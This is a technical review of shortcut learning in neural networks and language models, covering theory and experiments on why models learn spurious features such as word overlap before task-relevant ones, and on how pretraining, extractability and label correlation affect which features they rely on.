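LaBonte and Muthukumar prove how a network can learn a shortcut first even when the shortcut is the weaker predictor. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third coordinate is the shortcut feature, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ. The rest are random noise. A network that computes the XOR is always right, while one that copies the third coordinate is right 90% of the time when λ = 0.1.

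The third coordinate disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases, so its correlation with the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. The first two coordinates together determine the label, but each has zero correlation with it on its own. When the first is +1, for example, the second is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so both labels are equally likely.

The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All weights start small and random, so gradient descent at first counts every example equally. The gradient for a unit's weight on the third coordinate is proportional to 1/2 − λ, however many coordinates there are. The part of the gradient that moves the unit towards the XOR comes only from inputs for which the first two coordinates determine whether the unit switches on. For a unit with d small random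 weights, that is only about one input in √d, or one in ten if d is 100.

Training then passes through three phases:

1. In phase Ia, which is very short, each unit's weight for the third coordinate takes the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. In phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. By the end, the network's answer is simply the third coordinate for almost every input. Nothing suppresses the XOR yet. It can grow at a similar rate, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √d.
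3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The network is now confident, and right wherever the shortcut holds, so the shortcut weights grow more and more slowly. The push towards the XOR shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, which is gradient starvation in a network that is not linearised.

The main theorem describes the network after a number of steps proportional to log(d) divided by the learning rate. An earlier proof showed that this is roughly enough steps to learn the XOR without a shortcut. With the shortcut, as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third coordinate agrees with the label and to 0 on the counterexamples.

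The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of counterexamples must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. Only the analysis of phase II needs this condition. The proof that the network learns the shortcut first also works when the share is fixed, so the result about learning order is more general than the result about reliance.

### When counterexamples keep a fixed share

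If λ stays constant, the shortcut stops growing at the point where the pulls balance, which is again a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 at λ = 0.1. The push towards the XOR then no longer shrinks. LaBonte and Muthukumar study this case in a simplified version with a single hidden unit, where the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The XOR weight must therefore eventually overtake the shortcut, but this can take a long time when counterexamples are rare. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, the formula implies that, compared with 10% counterexamples, overtaking takes about 4.6 times as long with 1% and about 31 times as long with 0.1%.

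LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of small networks show the same pattern. With 100 coordinates, ten hidden units and a large enough λ, several units began to learn the XOR around step 500. The shortcut weights rose, then fell, but did not disappear. The network had split into units that computed the XOR and units that followed the shortcut, and it eventually classified the counterexamples correctly too. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have no full proof for the constant case.

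It may still be the more realistic case, since the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI is wrong for about a tenth of the pairs it applies to, which is not a vanishing share. But the model leaves out memorisation, which matters in fine-tuning. Its network trains on new examples at every step, while BERT trains on the same ones several times and can memorise the exceptions. A memorised counterexample has almost no loss, so it would stop moving BERT towards the task-relevant feature.

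The amount of noise in training may also affect which feature a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that smaller batches, which make each gradient step noisier, reduced a network's bias towards colour over digit shape, but adding random noise to the images increased it. Its theory predicts that training favours shortcuts when each step uses the full dataset and task-relevant features when each step uses a small batch, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two kinds of feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires large batches, so the two results do not conflict.

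### Strength multiplied by correlation

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a more general result about early training in June 2026, at the price of a linearised model. They give the shortcut feature a strength β_s and the task-relevant feature a strength β_c, and write α for the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If

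β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

then there is an initial period in which the network's average margin is positive on every example where the shortcut holds and negative on every counterexample. In other words, it does better than a coin flip on the former and worse on the latter.

The factor 2α − 1 is the shortcut's correlation with the label, the same quantity as 1 − 2λ in the XOR model. With 10% counterexamples, the shortcut needs to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the task-relevant feature. The condition combines two of the competing explanations, since correlation comes from the dataset and strength from how readily the network learns the feature. But Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave strength undefined, so their theorem does not explain why shortcuts would be stronger, whereas the XOR model explains this for one kind of shortcut.

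One data-selection method trains one network to exaggerate the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses, then uses both networks' losses to choose a small, balanced set of examples. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background is the shortcut, ordinary training on 10% of the data, chosen this way, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

### The order in which language models learn word patterns

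None of these networks processed language. For text, the closest equivalent of simplicity is interaction order, the number of tokens a model has to consider jointly. A word's frequency involves one token, and which word tends to follow another involves two.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested whether language models learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many. They built imitations of a dataset of short children's stories that preserve only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. To set that limit, they trained simplified transformers of different depths. Models with two, four and six layers can capture interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens, respectively. They then repeatedly replaced words in 620 real texts according to a simplified model's predictions. The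 two-layer model produced text such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

Next they trained a standard four-layer model of the BERT type on the real stories and tested it on the imitations as it learned. Up to about 6,000 steps, its loss was the same on all of them, so whatever it had learned by then was present even in the crudest imitation. After that, the curves separated:

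| Highest order preserved | When the loss stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word instead of masked ones, learned in the same order. Its loss on the low-order imitations levelled off within 500 steps. The main weakness is that Rende and colleagues could not rule out that the imitations kept traces of the original texts.

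Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a similar sequence in larger models. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. They generated one set of texts by drawing each token at random according to its overall frequency, and another by drawing each token according to the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts the first set as well as possible, but it does worse once it also learns the patterns of real sentences.

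The loss on both sets fell steeply, reached a low between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. The low came earlier for the single-token texts than for the token-pair texts. So the models first matched the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, and then learned longer patterns. The loss later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, because by then the predictions improved over the course of each text, as if the model were inferring the kind of text from the text itself.

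Both studies concern pretraining, where the task is to predict words. Applying them to fine-tuning requires knowing the order of each feature in the labelled dataset. A cue word has the lowest possible order, because a classifier can add a fixed amount to the score for "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, without considering any other word.

Entailment, by contrast, depends on both sentences together. Suppose that in each sentence either the lawyer follows the judge or the judge follows the lawyer, and that all four combinations are equally common. The premise entails the hypothesis if and only if the roles are the same in both. Knowing the roles in only one sentence doesn't help predict entailment, so this is the XOR problem again, with sentences in place of coordinates. It is harder than the original because each role depends on several words rather than a single coordinate.

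The word-overlap shortcut fits this account less well. A model has to consider two tokens jointly to notice that a word occurs in both sentences, so overlap is a more complex cue than a single token like "not". Detecting overlap is still simpler than comparing roles, but the gap is smaller, and interaction order alone does not obviously explain why BERT's accuracy on the reversed sentences in HANS was 0%.

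### Frequent or simple?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more general objection. They suggest that networks may actually favour patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and that these happen to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in text because a pair of words can never be more common than either word in it. A model that learned patterns strictly in order of frequency would therefore also tend to learn single words before pairs and pairs before triples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues also point out that research on simplicity bias uses several measures of simplicity that do not reduce to one another.

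*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features within a class slow the learning of the rarest ones.

Experiments on artificial data don't fully answer the objection. Every example in them contains both the simple feature and the complex one, but the complex feature can be broken down into rarer patterns. In the XOR model, the pattern "first coordinate +1, second −1" occurs in a quarter of the inputs, and the label is then always +1. The third coordinate is +1 in half of the inputs, and at λ = 0.1 the label is then +1 nine times out of ten. If these patterns are scored by LMI, as words are, the shortcut pattern gets 0.26 and the XOR pattern 0.17. A learner guided by this kind of frequency would therefore also start with the shortcut.

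The two accounts diverge when the shortcut is less reliable. At λ = 0.3, the shortcut's score falls to 0.12, below that of the XOR pattern, so a learner guided by frequency should learn the XOR first. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which covers any fixed λ below one half, shows that the network still learns the shortcut first if there are enough coordinates. In this model at least, simplicity determines the order, because a network with random weights starts with units that respond to single coordinates but none that respond specifically to the XOR. A pretrained model does not start from random weights, so what counts as simple for it may depend on the features it learned in pretraining.

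## The view that pretraining makes some features easier to use

Fine-tuned BERT does not use some of the information in its vectors. Researchers can detect this information with a probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether they encode some property of the text. Lovering and colleagues point out that probes recover semantic roles from BERT's vectors, such as which noun names the follower in "the lawyer followed the judge", with over 90% accuracy. That should be enough to distinguish this sentence from "the judge followed the lawyer", but BERT fine-tuned on MNLI relies on word overlap instead.

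In the 2026 search by Ravuru and Srivastava, three measures of word overlap had the largest effects on BERT and RoBERTa. Intervening on them lowered the probability the models assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points on average.

Lovering and colleagues propose that a probe's accuracy shows whether a representation contains a feature, but not how easily a classifier can extract it. They argue that fine-tuning favours the more extractable of two useful features, and that the model switches to the other only if the dataset contains counterexamples to the first.

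### Counting the bits

They measured extractability with a method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which treats learning as data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, which say whether each sentence contains a certain feature. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They proceed as follows:

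1. Alice sends the labels for a small first block of data, such as 0.1% of it, without compression. With K possible labels, each one costs log2 K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a classifier on the labels sent so far. They use the same starting weights and the same procedure, so they end up with identical classifiers, and Alice never has to send the weights.
3. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next, larger block. A label costs −log2 p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
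4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length. With two possible labels, an uncompressed label takes one bit. A correct label takes about 0.014 bits if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.99, and about 6.6 bits if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.01.

In a hypothetical example, two features have 1,000 labels each. A classifier guesses until it has seen 10 examples of the first feature or 500 of the second, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Encoding the labels takes about 24 bits for the first feature and about 507 for the second, yet a probe trained on all 1,000 labels would be equally accurate on both.

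Accuracy can even be higher for the feature that is harder to extract. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a random tag assigned to that word. On the lowest layer, the probe was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% accurate on the parts of speech, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the parts of speech only 173,000.

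The variational version directly counts the information needed to describe the classifier's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that this version often gives loose bounds, while the step-by-step version gives tighter ones that agree better with how well a model generalises.

### From bits to learning speed

Description length is closely related to how fast a classifier learns. Let L(i) be the expected loss on a new example after training on i examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, write the expected description length of n labels as

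L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)

This is the area under the curve that plots loss against the amount of training data. If a classifier needs only a few examples to learn a feature, the curve drops early and the area is small.

The curve is plotted against the number of examples rather than gradient steps. The two rise together during a first pass through a dataset, so a network can probably also learn a feature early if the area under its curve is small. But each curve describes a feature learned alone, so experiments are needed to show whether the network still favors that feature when two are available at once.

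The result also depends on the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues compare two representations of the same inputs. One contains a copy of the label with some errors. The other contains raw bits from which a classifier can compute the label exactly, once it has seen enough examples to learn which bits matter. The noisy copy has the shorter description length on small datasets, while the raw bits have the shorter one on large datasets. The noisy copy is much like a shortcut feature, and the exact computation is like a task-relevant one.

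Lovering and colleagues used the same method but let all the pretrained network's weights change while it learned a feature, whereas probes normally leave them frozen. Their description lengths therefore measure how readily the whole model learns a feature in fine-tuning, not just what its original vectors contain. They compared two features by dividing the shortcut's description length by that of the task-relevant feature. A ratio above 1 means the task-relevant feature is easier to extract.

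### One shortcut, four rules

Their first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small network without pretraining. The shortcut feature was always the presence of the number 2. The task-relevant feature was one of four rules, which differed greatly in difficulty:

| Label is positive if the sequence | Bits for the shortcut | Bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| contains a 1 | 360 | 290 |
| begins with a repeated number | 420 | 175,740 |
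| has a repeated number anywhere in a row | 370 | 242,200 |
| begins and ends with the same number | 370 | 397,640 |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without compression takes 200,000 bits, and the last two rules needed more than that. The classifiers trained on the small early blocks had overfitted, and a label takes many bits to send when the classifier confidently predicts the wrong one.

The training set had 200,000 sequences. Half had both features and half had neither, so the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but broke the rule. When the rule was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. With harder rules, it kept following the shortcut until counterexamples were much more common. With the hardest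 rule, it failed even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

At any given rate of counterexamples, the number 2 predicted the label equally well in all four tasks, so its predictive value cannot explain why the network stopped relying on it easily in one task but not in the others. But the network had no pretraining, so simplicity bias explains the result just as well.

Some networks that got the counterexamples right had probably not learned the intended rule either. They did well on sequences that followed the rule and contained a 2, but badly on sequences that followed the rule without containing a 2. Training included no sequences of the second kind, so a network could fit all the training data by requiring both features.

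### Twenty pairs of features in English

The second experiment used pretrained models and English sentences generated from templates. The models had to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. One of three rules determined the label: subject-verb agreement, the use of words such as "ever" that need a negative context, or the placement of gaps after words such as "what". Lovering and colleagues paired these rules with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense and particular words, making 20 pairs in total.

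In one pair, the rule is subject-verb agreement and the shortcut is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features and is grammatical. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because "lawyer" is singular but the verb doesn't agree with "teachers".

Each training set had 2,000 sentences, again with 0% to 50% counterexamples. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest counterexample rate at which the model reached an F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.99. They calculated the rank correlation between this rate and the ratio of description lengths across the 20 pairs. A value of −1 would mean that the model always needs fewer counterexamples when the task-relevant feature is relatively easier to extract.

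Lovering and colleagues also did this with the area under the validation loss curve instead of description length. In a separate summary, they report correlations with the average F-score, which are expected to be positive.

| Model | Description length and evidence needed | Loss-curve area and evidence needed | Description length and average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | 0.79 |
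| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The pattern holds for all four pretrained models on all three measures, but it is unreliable for the LSTM, whose word vectors do not depend on context. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 rules even without a competing shortcut.

The way Lovering and colleagues measured the rule's extractability could have inflated the correlations. Sentences that follow the rule without the shortcut are hard to generate, so the researchers trained the model to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is almost the same task as the final test. But with loss-curve areas, the rule's extractability alone had a correlation of only 0.04 for RoBERTa and 0.10 for GPT-2 with the evidence needed. The shortcut's extractability alone had a correlation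 of −0.72 for RoBERTa, as strong as the ratio's. For these models, at least, the results depended mostly on how easy the shortcut was to extract.

In some pairs the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut. For example, one shortcut for the gap sentences was that every noun is singular, and the pretrained models learned it much more slowly than the gap rule. When the ratio was high, the models followed the rule even if the training data had no counterexamples and both features predicted the label equally well.

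This is the best evidence for the pretraining view. Word statistics alone don't explain why the model would favor the rule, and simplicity explains it only if there is some reason to count a grammatical dependency between distant words as simple. Pretraining can explain it, because predicting billions of words has required the model to keep track of such dependencies.

### Whether ease causes use

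Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes a model to rely on it. To test this, they suggest training a model on a task such as parsing, which might make syntax more extractable, and then checking whether the model uses different features when fine-tuned. They also tested only finished models. Their experiments measure which features a model relies on, and the only evidence they give about the order of learning is how quickly a model learns each feature alone.

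Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, directly varied how easy a feature was to use, though not with language data. They built inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the task-relevant feature, and scaled up the part of the input that carried the shortcut. This made the shortcut easier to detect but no more predictive. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough scaling, they did so even when the shortcut was the worse predictor. The effect grew with the number of layers and was barely present in linear networks.

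The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times as large, the network relied more on it even though its colour was less predictive.

Even without pretraining, some features are easier for a network to use than others. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour was easiest to read from untrained image networks, followed by shape and then texture. According to Hermann and colleagues, the paper also found that when two image features were equally predictive, training usually favoured the one that was easier to read before training. Simplicity bias could then be seen as extractability in a network with random weights, and pretraining as a process that changes which features are most extractable.

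*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used models that learned to count one token in pretraining and another in fine-tuning, and varied how common the second token was in pretraining. If that token was rare, the fine-tuned model did well only when a shortcut feature was present. The task is very simple, but the result is causal evidence that pretraining affects reliance on shortcuts.

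However, a feature's ease of use is not always independent of its correlation with the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by training on separate labels for each feature, so a shortcut's description length did not depend on how well it predicted the task's label.

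### Represented early, preferred late

If pretraining determines which features are easy to use, more pretraining should change which features a model relies on. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). Each of its 20 tasks pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the". Both features predict the label perfectly in training, but each test sentence has only one of them. The score runs from −1, if the model always follows the surface feature, to 1, if it always follows the linguistic one.

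Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa model, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Most models learned the features almost perfectly, including on sentences from new templates, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the four linguistic features poorly.

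The preference for linguistic features came much later. Without counterexamples, all the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface features. The public model was the only one with a consistent linguistic bias, and it still chose the surface feature much of the time. More pretraining also reduced the evidence needed to change a model's preference:

| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
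|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1%, if ever |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already close with none |

The training sets had 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is ten sentences. Even with none of these, the public model usually followed a linguistic feature instead of the word "the", although "the" predicted the label perfectly. Among the surface features, most models made little use of sentence length but had a strong tendency to use title-style capitalisation.

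Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of this pretraining goes into learning which features matter rather than how to represent them. Extractability could also explain their results. They showed that a model could learn a feature from thousands of sentences, but did not measure how few it needed. Linguistic features may have kept getting easier to extract long after they first became learnable, and the model's preference for them may have grown as a result. Measuring description lengths at each size of pretraining could distinguish the two explanations, but neither study did this.

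Later results show that other things matter besides the amount of text. The 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, included MSGS as a hidden test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports a score of 0.26 for Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and 0.24 for the public RoBERTa model. ELC-BERT, whose training set was about 3% the size of BERT's, scored 0.47. It had a modified architecture and was trained for more than 450 passes over its data, so it processed about as much text in total as BERT. The competition dropped test sentences with rare words, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

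### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and receives a score instead of a correct label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' experiment in this setting in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a certain feature and in a negative tone if it did not. A second model scored the tone. In one task, the task-relevant feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

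GPT-2 showed the same bias toward features that are easy to extract. When trained without counterexamples, it earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features if the task-relevant one was relatively easy to extract. It also needed more counterexamples when that feature was harder to extract. On the easiest task, the model needed no counterexamples to do well on prompts with only the shortcut, while on three progressively harder tasks it needed rates of 1%, 5% and 50%.

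Under reinforcement learning, a high rate of counterexamples also caused the reward to collapse on prompts with both features in the hardest task, which involved counting spaces. Supervised fine-tuning mostly avoided this kind of failure. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. They excluded runs in which training had clearly failed and tested only one pair of features at a time. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

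### How predicting masked words could help

*On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang, 2023) proposes a mechanism by which pretraining on masked words, as in BERT, could make task-relevant features easier to use. Chiang assumes that the context (C), meaning all the text except the shortcut word (X), determines the label (Y), while X only predicts it well.

During pretraining, the model learns to estimate Π, the probability of each possible word in X's position given C. Chiang proves that if these estimates are perfect, Π carries at least as much information about the label as the word itself. The argument has three steps:

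1. Π captures everything that the context reveals about X. Once Π is known, the rest of C gives no further information about X.
2. The label is a function of C, so once Π is known, X gives no further information about the label either.
3. The uncertainty about Y given Π is therefore the same as the uncertainty given both Π and X, which cannot be greater than the uncertainty given X alone.

A second theorem shows that a simple classifier's error can shrink about as fast with more examples when it learns from Π as when it learns from X. Fine-tuning can therefore use an alternative that comes from the context and is as easy to learn as the shortcut. On this account, simplicity bias remains after pretraining, but the model now has a better feature that is also simple to use.

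Chiang first tested the idea on a small artificial problem in which the shortcut matched the label 96% of the time. With 500 possible contexts, a two-layer network took 1,953 steps on average to classify everything correctly. After pretraining to predict the shortcut from the context, it took 857. When the shortcut was unrelated to the label, pretraining made almost no difference.

This experiment also tracked the weights during training, which gives evidence about the order in which the model learns features. Without pretraining, the weights on the shortcut grew faster at first than those on the context. With pretraining, the shortcut weights stopped growing after a few steps.

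Chiang next tested hate speech detection, where the shortcut feature was the mention of an identity such as "gay" or "black". Chiang kept BERT's word vectors and pretrained models with BERT's architecture on the task's own texts, using different rules for what to mask. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models wrongly flagged harmless texts that mention an identity.

| Pretraining | False positive rate |
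|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Ordinary masking | 25.1% |
| Identity words never masked | 32.5% |
| Equally many random words left unmasked | 25.7% |

The last two rows compare rules that masked the same number of words on average. The model relied more on identity words if it had never had to predict them. In a second task, recognising names, the model was also less accurate on names that were not in the training data if pretraining had never masked names. But most of the improvement over no pretraining remained when the identity words were never masked, so the proposed mechanism accounts for only part of the benefit.

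The theorems have gaps, some of which Chiang points out. They do not show that a network will use Π rather than X, and practitioners fine-tune on text without masks. The model's predictions for other words in the sentence may also depend on the shortcut word, which would reintroduce its influence.

Chiang's proof does not cover the best-known shortcut words in natural language inference and fact verification, because its main assumption fails for them. If someone masks "not" in "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", the remaining words and the evidence no longer determine whether the claim is true. "Not" is a shortcut feature when a model uses it alone, but it is also part of the meaning that the model has to compare with the evidence.

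## Whether correlation with a label predicts which features a model uses

In controlled experiments by Lovering and colleagues and by Hermann and colleagues, models often relied on the easier of two features even when it predicted the label no better than the other. Features that predict the label equally well can therefore influence a model's predictions unequally, so word statistics alone do not decide what a model learns.

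*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar result for GPT-3 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. When sentiment and a shallow cue such as punctuation predicted the labels equally well, the models showed a strong bias toward using sentiment. Instructions and meaningful label names could often shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome.

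Correlation alone therefore does not determine which features a model uses. It could still predict this well in real datasets, where thousands of words appear more often with one label than another. To find out, researchers need a way to tell whether a model uses a cue. They also need to decide when using a cue is a mistake, and they disagree about that.

### If every single-word correlation is a shortcut

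Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position: in language understanding, any correlation between a single feature and a label is a shortcut. They assume that in an ideal dataset with K labels, each word on its own says nothing about the label:

p(y | x_i) = 1/K for every word x_i and every label y

Their example is the word "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows it can also occur in negated or sarcastic sentences and would not judge a review by that word alone.

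Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model the resulting bias as rejection. A person draws an example from the ideal dataset and, if it combines "amazing" with a negative label, discards it with probability r and draws again. With two labels, 1/(2 − r) of the "amazing" examples are then positive, or two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change this share but makes the bias easier to detect, so larger datasets have more detectable artifacts.

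To detect them, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI. They tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01, with a strict correction for the number of tests, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

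The z statistic grows with the square root of a word's frequency, while LMI grows in direct proportion to it, so z favours common words less. With the SNLI counts that Román Jaimes reports, z for contradiction is about 60 for "nobody is" and about 33 for "in the", whereas LMI ranks "in the" higher. But many ordinary words also have a high z, including "for" and "to", which have the two highest values for neutral.

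Gardner and colleagues then tested whether such words influence trained models. They gave a model one word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then swapped the two, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the word's label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. In a model fine-tuned on SNLI, the high-z words raised the label's probability more than the low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was 2.2 points in a model fine-tuned on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

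On average, then, correlation predicts what a model associates with a word. But a model that receives only one word has no other information to use, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument also applies to combinations of words. In a training set of four examples, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so the dataset meets the ideal of uninformative single words. A model can still memorise the four pairs and then wrongly classify "not very good" as positive. Context can reverse the meaning of a pair as easily as that of a single word, so pairs would also have to be uninformative, then triples, and so on, until no combination of words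 predicted the label and the model had nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all these correlations is desirable. When a text leaves things out, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model without such defaults would understand less.

### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show that a word's correlation with the label is separate from its effect on the label. Each sentence has a topic, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious", and the label is the sentence's sentiment. A word affects the label if changing only that word can change the sentiment.

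Three numbers control the grammar. The first, α, sets how strongly topic correlates with sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged, so the topic correlates with the label without affecting it.

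The other two numbers, β₊ and β₋, set how often sentences use negation. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious").

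Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and negation occurs in 10% of each. Negation then does not correlate with sentiment, but adding or removing it reverses the sentiment. The adjective correlates strongly, since 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive. If negation instead occurs in half of each group, the adjective's correlation disappears too, although replacing it with its opposite still reverses the sentiment.

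| Part of the sentence | When it does not correlate with sentiment | Does changing it affect sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | α = 0 | No |
| Verb, plain or negated | β₊ = β₋ | Yes |
| Adjective | β₊ = 1 − β₋ | Yes |

All three parts meet Gardner and colleagues' ideal only if α is zero and both β values are one half. A larger grammar would have many more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects real language almost never to meet them. He concludes that correlations are worth removing when the feature has no effect on the label, as with the topic here. These correlations are also the least reliable, because it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. They cannot be identified from the dataset's counts alone, only with knowledge of how the task works.

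With both β values at one half, sentiment is the XOR of the verb and the adjective, so a model has to use both.

### Cues that the label depends on

Eisenstein's distinction applies directly to the best-known shortcut features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. They define two probabilities:

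- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed and the rest of the text stayed the same.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

The name of a film's director has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency for the sentiment of a review. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency for contradiction. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and nobody can determine the label if "not" is hidden, but many other hypotheses with "not" are true. Joshi and colleagues place word overlap in the same category. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing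 "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis removes both the overlap and the entailment.

They also showed that a network can represent a necessary cue that has no correlation with the label. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were the same, so the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was the XOR of that rule and the presence of a 2. As the correlation between the presence of a 2 and the label fell, its presence became harder to decode from the vectors of networks trained on the first task, but it stayed easy to decode in networks trained on the second, even at zero correlation.

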